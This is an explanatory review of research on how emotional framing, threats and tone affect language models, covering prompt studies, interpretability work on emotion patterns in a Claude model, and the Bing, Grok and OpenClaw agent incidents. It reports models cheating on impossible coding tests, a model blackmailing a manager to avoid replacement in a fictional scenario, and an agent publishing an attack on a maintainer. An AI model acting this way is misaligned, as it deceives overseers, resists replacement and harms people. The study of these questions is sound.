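On five sets of questions, EmotionRL did at least as well as the average fixed emotion and often better, though the gains were modest. Zhao and colleagues conclude that emotional framing can help a model slightly if the emotion suits the question.

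The experiment shows that choosing the wording for each question can help, but the benefit may not come from the emotion. Researchers could check this by training the same network to choose between six unemotional openings, such as "Here is the next question" and "I have a question for you". If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from varying the wording.

### Joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity

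Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, also looked at whether emotional prompts make a model more sycophantic (more inclined to tell users what they want to hear). The four researchers, all based at high schools, wrote 17 prompts expressing joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity. GPT-4o mini then wrote another 415 at emotional intensities from 1 to 10. The same model answered the prompts and judged the results, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it may have responded to its own writing habits.

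Encouragement that the researchers wrote themselves changed accuracy the most, raising it from 91% to 93%. Their angry prompts lowered accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. But accuracy without emotional text ranged from 89% to 93% across the comparisons, a wider range than any effect of emotion. The researchers ran no significance tests.

To measure sycophancy, the study had GPT-4o mini compare the feedback it gave on arguments, mathematics and poems with and without the emotional text, and choose the more positive version. A score of 0.5 means the emotion made no difference. Joyful prompts written by the model scored between 0.52 and 0.66, encouraging ones between 0.61 and 0.73, and insecure ones between 0.22 and 0.27. Angry prompts scored close to 0.5.

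Patel and colleagues conclude that positive prompts increase sycophancy, but their own handwritten encouraging prompts scored below 0.5 on mathematics and poems. Positive feedback is also not necessarily sycophantic, since a cheerful user may get a warmer reply that still points out every mistake in a poem. The scores are better evidence of tone mirroring, because replies were more positive after cheerful messages and less positive after doubtful ones. Replies to angry prompts showed no clear mirroring.

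The toxicity test is weak evidence of how models reply to angry users because, according to the paper, GPT-4o mini rated the toxicity of the prompts themselves, with and without the emotional text. Average toxicity was 0.1% to 1.9% lower with the emotional text, perhaps because an extra harmless sentence made a toxic passage seem slightly less toxic. The results tables also combine all the intensities, so they can't show whether furious prompts had more effect than mildly annoyed ones.

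### Do threats and payments work?

Users have also tried bribing and threatening models. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024), inspired by a social media post claiming that tips improve answers, tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with wordings that ranged from "I won't tip by the way" to an offer of $1,000. *Trust Over Fear* (2026) describes a collection of system prompts with lines such as "if you fail, you will be replaced by a better model". More than 13,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred the collection.

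A threat often comes with an order, and *The Compliance Trap* (Kumar, 2026) tested the two separately. The study gave 11 models 291 tasks, some of which called for declining an unanswerable question, asking for clarification or pointing out an error. Some prompts threatened the model with shutdown or replacement, some gave an order such as "Answer ALL questions" and "Do not refuse", and some did both.

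The threat alone changed accuracy by less than three percentage points in every model. Adding the order caused large drops in eight of the 11 models, and the same eight did worse when the order came with a harmless message instead of a threat. The table shows how many points five of the 11 lost.

| Model | Threat and order | Order without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.2 | 9.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 20.8 | 17.0 |
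| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.9 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

Much of the drop in accuracy came from models following the order not to refuse, although Kumar describes it as a collapse in their ability to judge what they know. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was threatened and told not to refuse, it mostly stopped refusing, and its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell from 100% to 15.7%. Its accuracy on answerable questions held steady. The threat seemed to make DeepSeek more likely to follow the order, but it made Gemini less likely to.

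Incentives can work in a similar way. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna label people's occupations from texts. If a text didn't mention an occupation, the correct label was "cannot determine". The paper measured how much more often the model gave an unsupported occupation for famous people than for invented ones. Offering money for any answer other than "cannot determine" raised this difference from 17.0% to 29.3%, unsurprisingly, since the offer rewards guessing. Threatening to remove the model for low accuracy also raised it, to 25.7%, although the threat was meant to make the labels more accurate.

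*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), by contrast, found that incentives stated only in words had little effect on agents. Those incentives mostly restated a goal the agent already had, such as making sales. The offer to Luna gave it a new reason to prefer one kind of answer, which may explain the difference.

Praise can affect how confident an answer sounds. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), GPT-OSS-20B expressed uncertainty in 13% to 17% of its answers when the prompt praised caution and in 4% when it praised confidence. Its accuracy was the same under both prompts in one setting. In the other, it got three more answers out of 24 right when the prompt praised caution, which is too small a difference to mean much.

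### Can a model score as anxious?

In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure how anxious a person feels at that moment. Its 20 items include "I am tense" and "I am worried", and total scores range from 20 to 80. For people, a score of 45 or above counts as high anxiety.

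GPT-4 averaged 30.8 without any other text. Adding a first-person account of a traumatic event before each item raised the average to 67.8, and a military story raised it to 77.2. The paper reports that adding a relaxation exercise after the trauma story brought the average down to 44.4, but its table of individual scores gives 45.3. Emotionally neutral text raised the score less than any of the trauma stories and lowered it less than any of the relaxation exercises.

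These scores show that distressing text can strongly affect how a model answers later questions about feelings, but not that GPT-4 felt anxious. Ben-Zion and colleagues say they use "anxiety" as a metaphor. A model that has just read a soldier's first-person account may well rate "I am tense" as the soldier would.

The scores are also not evidence of a lasting mood. The researchers sent each of the 20 items as a separate prompt, so GPT-4 carried nothing over from one item to the next, and they included the story every time. The experiment did not test whether a distressing message keeps affecting replies later in an ordinary chat.

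The more practical concern is whether upsetting text makes a model perform worse. Ben-Zion and colleagues did not measure that, but relied on *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023), which gave twelve models an anxiety questionnaire and tested them for social bias. They say that text that raised anxiety scores also made the models more biased. The text could have caused both changes separately, so a high score would not by itself predict biased answers.

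A model's self-reported motivation can rise without its performance improving. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), guilt-inducing prompts raised Mistral 7B's self-reported motivation before a task from 81.0 to 89.8, but its performance score barely changed, from 5.105 to 5.108. When offered money, the model also reported more motivation beforehand but performed slightly worse.

Questionnaire answers also depend on how the questions are presented. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models 27 choices between a small reward now and a larger one later. They measured impatience by how steeply the models discounted later rewards. In a new conversation, a sentence telling the models they were under pressure made them 2.8 times as impatient. When the same sentence came after the models had already answered the questions once, impatience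 rose 12.6-fold. The researchers suggest that the models took the repeated questions as a request to answer differently.

### Pressure on an impossible coding task

*Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026), a study by one independent researcher, measured what models did rather than how they said they felt. It used four programming tasks that cannot be done as specified. One task was to write a function that adds up a list of any length in a fixed amount of time, without loops or the built-in sum function. A model could either admit that this was impossible or write code that worked only for the examples it had been shown.

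Each run had three turns. In the first, the model received the task and some of the tests, while others stayed hidden. In the second, it received its results and one of eight messages. In the third, it had to give a final answer. Usman ran each task five times with each message on Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, for a total of 20 runs per message.

| Message | What it told the model | Honest wording | Shortcut wording | Passed only the visible tests | Passed all hidden tests |
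|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Be truthful | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Curiosity | Explain why it's impossible | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encouragement | Honesty is right | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Shame | You failed where others succeeded | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Approval | Senior leaders are watching | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Threat | The project may be cut; hidden tests aren't being checked | 2 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Urgency | The system is down; make the visible inputs work | 3 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
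| Pressure | A narrow shortcut is acceptable | 0 | 11 | 3 | 5 |

The messages differ in much more than emotion. "Pressure" explicitly permits a shortcut, and "threat" and "urgency" hint at permission. The calm and encouraging messages ask for honesty, while the curious one says the task is impossible. Only "shame" and "approval" give no such guidance, and neither produced any shortcut wording. Usman similarly concludes that permission to aim for the visible tests is a stronger trigger than general stress.

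The word counts exaggerate even that effect. The phrases counted as shortcut wording included "visible tests" and "narrow shortcut", which both appear in the pressure message, so a reply could count as a shortcut just for repeating the user's words. Similarly, the calm and curious messages contain "cannot" and "general case", which counted as honest wording. A better measure is whether the code passed only the visible tests, which happened in three runs with the pressure message and none with the calm one. That difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.23).

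The last column may be more revealing. The tasks were impossible under their rules, so code that passed all the hidden tests probably broke a rule, for instance by using a forbidden loop. The code passed them all in seven runs with shame, nine with approval and one with the calm message. Shame and approval may have pushed the model to get results at the expense of the rules. But the calm message had told it to respect the constraint, which could explain the difference. A plain "Please revise your answer" would have been a better baseline.

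In a separate comparison, a larger version of the model, Qwen 3.5 2B, used honest wording in 15 of 20 runs with the calm message and 2 of 20 with pressure. Shortcut wording rose from one run to seven. The problem with repeated phrases applies here too.

Usman also examined the models' internal activity. For each message, Usman averaged the activity at the end of the model's replies and subtracted the average for the calm message. The resulting pattern of numbers, called a direction, describes how the activity differed. The directions for approval and urgency were almost the same, with a similarity of 0.957 on a scale where 1 means identical. Curiosity and urgency scored −0.252, which the paper calls opposite, although true opposites would score −1.

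A larger internal difference did not mean more shortcuts. Urgency produced the largest difference (41.0) and shortcut wording in three runs, while pressure produced the smallest difference (24.1) and shortcut wording in 11 runs. The measurements came from the end of each reply, so they may partly reflect the reply's wording.

Usman tested whether the pressure direction affected behaviour by adding it to the models' activity as they chose between an honest option and a shortcut. This raised the probability of the shortcut from 51.8% to 58.7% in the 2B model but lowered it from 15.8% to 11.8% in the 0.8B model. The test included only four such choices, so it is much weaker evidence than Anthropic's experiments with desperation in a far larger model.

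### Factual answers and open-ended work

Open-ended work leaves a model more to decide than a school mathematics problem does. The model may have to decide how long to look for a bug, whether to admit failure and which of two conflicting instructions to follow. Emotional framing could affect those decisions without making the model worse at arithmetic.

Threats on their own don't seem to increase cheating much. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had five models play puzzles such as Wordle with access to an exploitable bug and a hidden file containing the answer. Promising a reward, threatening punishment or telling the model it would be replaced if it lost had little effect on how often it cheated. The Claude and Gemini models cheated less under greater threat. Harder puzzles generally led to more cheating.

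Messages about repeated failure may affect models more than threats do. Ozer and Nti gave models 20 programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so code that followed the specification could not pass every test. Two Claude models never cheated. The other three in the main experiment cheated in 68% of runs without pressure, 67% when threatened with shutdown, and 86% after a message about repeated failure and criticism. The researchers had planned to analyse both kinds of pressure together, and that result was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They separated the two only afterwards, so the effect of failure still needs to be tested in a new experiment.

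Even if the finding holds up, emotion might not be the cause. A message about repeated failure also contains the information that the earlier approach was not accepted, which is a reason to try something else. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing harsh criticism with a neutral statement that the earlier attempts had failed.

*Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that in ordinary coding, prompts using pressure and urgency were associated with less correct and less secure code. The study tested eight ways of influencing people on five open models and collected about 180,000 pieces of code, far more than the other studies of conduct. But urgency also suggests that speed matters more than care, and the models may have been responding to that. *Trust Over Fear* found that frightening a debugging agent did not motivate it, while an agent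 with a trusting system prompt found fewer surface problems but 59% more hidden ones.

Clear instructions had a much larger effect than any emotional message in these studies. Ozer and Nti ran 280 more attempts at their contradictory tasks with seven models, telling them that the specification took priority over the tests and that reporting a conflict was acceptable. Five of the models had cheated in at least 65% of earlier runs, but none of the seven cheated with these instructions, even after the message about repeated failure.

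## Is tone matching learned from human conversation?

Language models probably learn to match tone from human writing, but that writing also contains many people who stay calm. Pretrained models without post-training tend to follow the tone and style of a text closely, often more closely than people do. Post-training weakens this tendency for hostility. Experiments on the internals of one Claude model suggest that it represents the user's emotion separately from the emotion of its own reply.

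### What would a text predictor learn?

People on the internet often answer toxic remarks with toxic replies. *The CRINGE Loss* (2022) argued that conversational models learn this habit from such exchanges. This explanation doesn't require the model to have a motive such as revenge. Suppose that 40% of hostile messages in a model's training text get a hostile reply, compared with 5% of neutral messages. A model that predicted this text perfectly would reproduce both rates.

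Post-training should make hostile replies rarer, but it may not remove the link between a user's hostility and the model's. Suppose it divides the odds of a hostile reply by 100, whatever the user wrote. The rate after a hostile message would fall from 40% to 0.66%, and the rate after a neutral one from 5% to 0.05%. Most users would never see a hostile reply, but one would still be about 13 times as likely after a hostile message as after a neutral one.

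Matching should also be stronger in role-play, because the prompt can specify that the next speaker is angry. It might grow in long conversations too, as hostile turns build up and the text looks more like a quarrel.

### Do untuned models match more?

Tests of toxic text mostly support the first prediction. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that untuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B were highly prone to mirroring offensive prompts, with toxicity scores sometimes above 98%. Versions tuned to follow instructions were much less toxic but still produced some toxic text. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) also found that instruction tuning lowered toxicity in all four Llama and Gemma models tested.

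A model could become milder after every kind of prompt and still match the prompt's tone as closely, so lower toxicity doesn't necessarily mean weaker matching. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) came closer to measuring matching by correlating the toxicity of each prompt with the toxicity of the model's continuation. The correlation was 0.65 for untuned models and 0.44 for instruction-tuned ones, so the prompt's toxicity accounted for about 42% of the variation in the continuation's toxicity for untuned models and 19% for instruction-tuned ones.

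Models also trained on people's preferences between replies had a correlation of 0.49, slightly higher than the instruction-tuned group's. More post-training therefore doesn't always mean less matching, although the two groups contained different models and may have differed in other ways.

All these tests are weak evidence about retaliation, because a model that continues an offensive passage in the same vein isn't answering an insult to itself. In *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025), tuned models replied to hateful messages, mostly with caring and approval. Their replies were generally more positive than those of human experts, who sometimes answered with anger. The models were compensating for the hostility, but their task was to counter hate speech, so the pattern may not carry over to a user who swears while asking for help with a spreadsheet.

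### How closely do models follow a speaker's style?

The most direct comparison between models and people concerns style rather than hostility. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) tested models for linguistic convergence, the tendency of speakers to adapt their language to each other's. They used 707 everyday dialogues, 1,000 conversations from film scripts and 1,000 radio interviews. They gave a model at least the first five turns of each conversation, then had it generate one speaker's remaining turns.

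The researchers tested 16 models: four sizes each of Llama 3 and Gemma 3, with and without instruction tuning. They compared each new line with the other speaker's previous turn on four measures. For length and for function words (common words such as pronouns, articles and conjunctions), they used this score:

$$\text{match}=1-\frac{|a-b|}{a+b}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the values for the two turns. For length, a 15-word reply to a 10-word turn scores 0.8, and a 10-word reply scores 1. The other two measures were the overlap in proper nouns, such as people's names, and the share of the reply's words that were new, where a lower share means closer matching.

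Any two lines of English share some words by chance, so Blevins and colleagues used two baselines, a random line from the same collection and what the human speaker had said at that point. The table shows the results for the everyday dialogues, averaged over the four sizes of each model.

| Source of the reply | New words | Function-word match | Overlap in proper nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random line | 78.9% | 0.50 | 0.1% |
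| Person | 75.7% | 0.54 | 1.5% |
| Llama, untuned | 67.5% | 0.57 | 2.0% |
| Llama, tuned | 72.2% | 0.54 | 4.3% |
| Gemma, untuned | 67.0% | 0.57 | 1.9% |
| Gemma, tuned | 74.4% | 0.52 | 5.7% |

People's replies had 3.1 percentage points fewer new words than random lines did. Replies from the untuned Llama models had 11.3 points fewer, and those from the tuned models had 6.7 points fewer. By this measure, the untuned models matched the other speaker more than three times as much as people did, and tuning brought them closer to the human level.

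In 38 of the 48 combinations of model and collection, the model reused significantly more of the other speaker's words than the person had. Tuned models repeated more proper nouns than untuned ones in the everyday dialogues and film scripts, an exception to the general effect of tuning. Results differed in the radio interviews, where most models repeated fewer proper nouns than people did, and the tuned Gemma models used more new words.

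Larger models matched slightly less, but none of the 24 correlations between size and matching was statistically significant. The length results are less reliable than the rest because the paper's appendix gives each of the 16 models the same length score for the film scripts as for the radio interviews, which is almost certainly a copying error.

Some of the extra matching may not be adaptation. Untuned models scored higher than people on matching quantifiers, words such as "some" and "many", but the largest untuned Llama model used few of them whether or not the previous turn contained one. Most turns have no quantifier, so a model that rarely uses them will match most turns by default. Tuned Gemma models, by contrast, used conjunctions so often that their replies matched less.

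Blevins and colleagues suggest that matching comes from pretraining on complete documents, many of them by a single author. Such documents keep a consistent style, so a model learns to continue in the style it is given, which is different from learning that people return insults. Training on these documents would explain why untuned models can match more than people do, since people have more reason to keep a consistent style when finishing their own article than to match a stranger's style when replying.

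### Why matching style is not matching hostility

An assistant could score highly on these measures without being rude. If a user writes "You are useless and this is rubbish" and the assistant replies "You are right, this is rubbish and I am useless," the reply repeats most of the user's words but appeases the user. A sarcastic reply such as "Always a pleasure to work with someone so patient" is rude in return, though it repeats almost none of the user's words.

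Developers also work hard to prevent abuse but have little reason to care how many articles or pronouns a model uses. Post-training could therefore remove most hostile replies while leaving much of the stylistic matching. The study by Blevins and colleagues supports the general idea that models match the text they are continuing, but it can't show how often they return an insult.

### Role-play and long conversations

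The evidence from role-play mostly fits the imitation explanation. ChatGPT produced insults when it wrote lines for people in the parking disputes, and models given samples of real users' writing were more toxic than those users. But a role doesn't always override post-training. The forum post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 3.1 would not swear unless asked directly, even when told to imitate a sailor. This was an informal observation without a measured rate.

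The prediction for long conversations is less simple than it first appears. Suppose only one conversation in about 1,000 is a mutual quarrel, and each hostile message is five times as likely in a quarrel as elsewhere. After five hostile messages, the odds that the conversation is a quarrel are about three to one:

$$\frac{1}{1000}\times 5^5\approx 3.1$$

However, the assistant's own replies also count. If it has given five calm answers, and each is only a fifth as likely in a quarrel, the odds of a quarrel return to one in 1,000. The conversation then has one angry speaker and one calm one, and the most consistent continuation is for the calm speaker to stay calm.

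This matters only if models track who said what, and Blevins and colleagues found signs that they do. The researchers compared the first line each model wrote with the five turns before it. People's lines resembled their own earlier turns more than the other person's. On most measures, the models' lines likewise resembled the earlier turns of the speaker the model had replaced more than those of the other speaker.

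In the parking disputes, ChatGPT read the real, increasingly rude lines of the person it was voicing, so both sides of the transcript it was continuing grew ruder. An assistant talking to an abusive user normally has its own polite replies to continue from. Researchers could test whether this difference matters by making the assistant's earlier replies ruder while leaving the user's messages unchanged. If the next reply also became ruder, the model would be matching its own earlier tone as well as the user's.

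### Emotion concepts inside a Claude model

Anthropic's researchers looked for the internal patterns behind emotional behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 emotion words, including "calm", "angry" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each. The stories had to convey the emotion without naming it. The researchers then recorded the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each token, as it processed the stories. For each emotion $e$, they calculated:

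$$v_e=\bar a_e-\bar a$$

Here $\bar a_e$ is the average activity for stories about that emotion, and $\bar a$ is the average across all the emotions. The difference, $v_e$, is a pattern that distinguishes the emotion from the others. The researchers also removed components that were prominent in emotionally neutral text.

The patterns responded to meaning, not just to emotional words. In one test, a cheerful user reported taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" pattern became much stronger just before the reply.

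To see whether the patterns influence behaviour, the researchers strengthened or weakened them while the model was writing. Strengthening anger, desperation or fear made its replies harsher. Strengthening happiness, love or calm made it more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't, while weakening these patterns made it harsher. In one test, a user was frightened that their paintings predicted disasters. The model normally questioned this politely, but with the calm pattern weakened, it swore at the user and demanded in capital letters that they see a psychiatrist.

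The effects went beyond tone. The model cheated on impossible coding tasks about 5% of the time when the researchers suppressed desperation and about 70% of the time when they strengthened it. In a fictional scenario, an earlier version of the model learned that it was about to be replaced and that the manager responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of runs normally, 72% with desperation strengthened and none with calm strengthened.

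These interventions show that the patterns can cause harsh replies, but not that a user's insult activates them. If a user's anger carried over into the reply, the same emotion patterns should be active at the end of the user's message and just before the model answers. The researchers compared these two points in eight conversations and found a correlation of only 0.11. Activity just before the answer predicted the reply's emotional content better (0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

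One of the eight users complained that the last response had been completely unhelpful and a waste of time. Claude began its reply by saying it appreciated the directness. In all eight conversations, the "loving" pattern rose just before the reply, whatever the user had expressed.

The researchers chose these conversations because the user's emotion differed from the one expected in the reply, which made a low correlation likely. The result therefore shows only that the model can keep the two emotions separate. In other conversations, such as one with a very excited user, happiness was active for both the user and the model.

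A second experiment gives stronger evidence that Claude represents the two speakers' emotions separately. The researchers generated dialogues in which they varied each speaker's emotion independently, and found one set of patterns for the emotion of whoever was speaking and another, almost unrelated set for the other speaker's. They found the same separation when they replaced the user and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2". Claude seems to use a general mechanism for following characters in a dialogue, which fits the idea that it learned to do so from human writing.

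The researchers found no sign of a lasting mood. The patterns mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the current passage, though the model could use earlier parts of the conversation when they were relevant. A long run of insults could therefore affect a reply without any anger building up inside the model. The researchers can't rule out a persistent state that their methods missed.

They also compared the model before and after post-training. The patterns of emotional activity remained similar, with a correlation of 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for challenging ones, so most of them probably came from pretraining. Post-training weakened the "spiteful" and "enthusiastic" patterns and strengthened the "reflective" and "gloomy" ones. The shift was much the same for both kinds of prompt, which suggests that post-training changed the assistant's general manner rather than adding a defence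 against provocation.

### Could something other than imitation explain it?

A model may respond to what the text implies about the next speaker instead of copying the previous one. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reported an early example in Gopher, a family of untuned models from DeepMind. Larger versions produced more toxic continuations of toxic text. But when a description introduced the model as a "respectful, polite, and inclusive" conversation partner, toxicity tended to fall slightly with size, except after the most toxic prompts. The researchers also changed the test material to suit a dialogue, so the description may not account for the whole difference.

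This explanation is compatible with learning from human text, because a good predictor has to work out who is speaking, and human text includes both furious drivers and patient receptionists. But it gives a reason to doubt that an untuned model will always return hostility. Even before post-training, the Claude model in Anthropic's study answered extravagant praise with a polite denial that it was perfect, apparently because the format of the text called for an assistant's reply.

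Users may also want some kinds of matching, and post-training could then strengthen them. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) describes a test in which replies score well if their tone suits the user's feelings. In one example, a user is disappointed that her boyfriend has cancelled a date. "Stay positive!" fails, while a subdued reply saying that the letdown "really stings" passes. Training on judgements like these would teach a model to match sadness but not insults. That could explain why Patel and colleagues found more positive feedback after encouraging messages but no clear mirroring of anger.

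An emotional message can also carry an implied instruction. A user who swears in a friendly chat may be signalling that casual language is welcome, much as the "pressure" message in Usman's coding experiment conveyed that a shortcut was acceptable. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately*, from August 2026, the journalist had said nothing worse than "God damn" in a chat about a television series when ChatGPT responded with stronger language. ChatGPT might have treated the mild oath as permission, but simple copying can't be the whole explanation because it went further than the user had.

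Length and phrasing are easier to rule out. In their tests of accuracy, Zhao and colleagues required each emotional opening to be one sentence of five to eight words, so length was unlikely to explain differences between anger and happiness. Few studies of reply tone have been as careful, which is one reason Quan and Chen's results are hard to interpret.

A stricter experiment would compare hostile and neutral messages of the same length, with and without a system prompt asking for formal language. If the model matched the user's tone only when that prompt was absent, it would probably be treating that tone as a guide to the style the user wanted. If it matched the tone even with the prompt, imitation would be more likely.

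### Why do models swear when nobody has insulted them?

Language models can use a harsh tone even when the user isn't hostile. For *Who Else Gives a F*ck?* (2026), Vals AI searched for swearing in the reasoning and messages of 102 models across 200,353 attempts at benchmark tasks, such as rebuilding a program from scratch. Fourteen models swore at least once. MiMo V2.6 Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, swore most often, in 267 of its 3,247 runs (8.2%). It wrote "wtf" 1,944 times, about ten times as often as the next model.

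Most of the swearing was in the reasoning that a model writes before or between its messages. Vals AI looked separately at Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines. Among the other models, 33 graded runs contained the word "fuck", but the model never wrote it in a message. Of those runs, 29 failed.

Even so, swearing isn't a good warning of failure. In Vals AI's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026), 46 of 48 graded runs with the word failed, but so did about 75% of all graded runs, and 96% of the failures contained no such swearing. Almost all of the model's swearing occurred in long runs, which may have involved harder tasks. It also appeared in text claiming a breakthrough, such as "HOLY SHIT. FINALLY I UNDERSTAND THE TASK."

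Connor Frank, who wrote both reports, has a tentative explanation that fits the imitation account. As TechSpot describes it, models are now trained on harder problems and reach more dead ends, which may bring back the frustrated language that people use in similar situations. On this view, the model matches its tone to the situation rather than to another speaker.

Every model that swore in the Vals data came out on or after July 16, 2026, and this timing needs more explanation because people were swearing at computers long before then. The 44 older models never swore in 60,949 runs, although about half of those models produced too little readable reasoning for this to mean much. Older models could swear, however. TechSpot mentions a bug report from December 2025 in which Claude swore after failing to solve a broken coding challenge.

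On the same benchmark, MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in 19 of 198 runs and its predecessor, V2.5 Pro, in none of 198, so harder test tasks can't explain the change. The difference must come from the models, perhaps from how Xiaomi trained them or how much reasoning they write. Developers may increasingly reward models for correct final answers and focus less on the language of the reasoning. That would explain why the swearing appeared in the reasoning and not in the messages, but Vals couldn't test this because it didn't have access to the training methods.

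## When is tone matching a safety risk, and can it be exploited?

Tone matching is most dangerous when a model's replies reach people outside the conversation, or when the model can do more than write. Microsoft in 2023 and xAI in 2025 each named it as a cause of a public failure. In early 2026, an AI agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer. That case looks similar, but the programmer had not been rude to the agent.

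### Bing Chat in long conversations

Microsoft added a chat assistant to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and testers soon got bizarre replies. After the first week, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or not in the tone the company had designed.

Microsoft believed this had two causes. In very long sessions, the model could lose track of which question it was answering. It also sometimes tried to "respond or reflect in the tone in which it is being asked". The company added that this took a lot of prompting and that most users wouldn't run into it.

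Microsoft's explanation is an early case of a developer naming tone mirroring as a fault in its own product, but it came within days and without figures. Microsoft then limited each conversation to six turns and let users choose between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" replies. These changes don't help to identify the cause either, because the limit could have worked by giving the model less chance to get confused or less hostility to reflect. The limit also cut off people who had a good reason to keep talking, and Microsoft said it intended to raise it.

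### Grok and the instruction to reflect a post's tone

The closest public example of a chatbot returning an insult comes from Grok, which xAI runs on the social network X. In March 2025, a user asked Grok to list their "10 best mutuals", got no answer and posted harsh comments. Grok then replied in Hindi with slang and slurs, Deccan Herald (2025) reported. India's IT ministry asked X why this was happening.

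Grok did not respond to every provocation with abuse. When it was slow to answer a question about Indian politicians, users called it a coward. According to DW, it replied defiantly that it was "not afraid of anyone" and answered the question.

A much worse failure followed on July 8, 2025, when Grok spent hours praising Adolf Hitler, calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI, which blamed an update from the night before that had reactivated old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Its staff then tested the instructions, including by removing parts of them, and identified three lines as the main causes.

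One instruction told Grok to tell it like it is and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. A third read, "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." xAI said this third instruction had made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, instead of answering responsibly or refusing.

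Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, told members of Congress in a letter obtained by Jewish Insider that the old instructions had made the bot "overly susceptible to mirroring" certain posts. She called the episode a bug and said the underlying model had not changed.

The instruction was harmless when a user told a joke or wrote in Hindi, but it made no exception for hate. xAI had used these instructions before, so they may also have been active during the March exchange, although xAI's explanation covers only July.

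xAI's account rests on experiments, which makes it better evidence than Microsoft's. But it describes something broader than returning an insult. Grok took up the opinions in the posts as well as their tone, and the hatred was mostly aimed at other people, not at Grok.

Mirroring also can't explain all of the posts. Engadget notes that Grok sometimes made Nazi references without prompting. The historian Angus Johnston called the company's explanations "easily falsified", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The other two lines offer a partial explanation, because they encouraged offence and engagement whatever the user had written. A public instruction that xAI had added over the July 4 weekend also did this, by telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) points to that instruction and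 to Grok's training.

Users also told Grok that it had misidentified a woman it was attacking. CBS News reported that Grok acknowledged the apparent mistake several times, then resumed its antisemitic comments, sometimes later in the same conversation. It wasn't matching the tone of the people who corrected it, although it could still have been following older posts in the thread.

The members of Congress asked why the public shouldn't blame Grok's training data. xAI's experiments don't rule out the training data as a cause. An instruction to reflect a hateful post produces hateful text only if the model will write it, and another model might have refused. Outside researchers could test this by giving several models the three published lines with the same threads.

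### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the project that would make some code faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people set up agents with their own accounts and leave them to work. Shambaugh rejected the change, writing that the agent's website identified it as an AI and that the task was for human contributors. His message was brief but contained no insult.

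DeepakNess reports in *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer* that the agent replied about 30 minutes later with a link to an article about Shambaugh on its own blog. In the article, the agent accused him of gatekeeping, swore, and complained that he had rejected a 36% speed improvement after making a 25% improvement himself. The agent later published an apology.

The file that defined the agent's personality explains the article better than tone mirroring, which can't explain why the article was far ruder than the message it answered. The agent's anonymous operator later released the file, and Shambaugh reproduces it in full in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God", and its instructions were to swear when the situation called for it and not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it, but also not to be an asshole.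 An agent following this file could easily have treated an ordinary rejection as bullying.

The operator may not have written all of the agent's personality file. OpenClaw's standard version includes an invitation for the agent to edit its own personality, and the operator didn't know when the instruction "Don't stand down" had appeared. The operator had told the agent to blog often, and usually answered its messages about comments with "you respond, dont ask me".

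The agent may not have acted alone. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it went out, but the same statement says "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is probably missing a "not". Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI.

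Those estimates are Shambaugh's alone, and he was the target. His best evidence is the agent's activity on GitHub. He found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the article eight hours in. No person could have typed every step, but one short message from the operator would have been enough to start the attack. Willison (2026), in a post of the same name, thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but that it would also be trivial to instruct one to do it.

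The operator had switched between models from several companies, so it isn't clear whose model wrote the article. No developer has explained this case, unlike the Bing and Grok cases.

### Who could get hurt?

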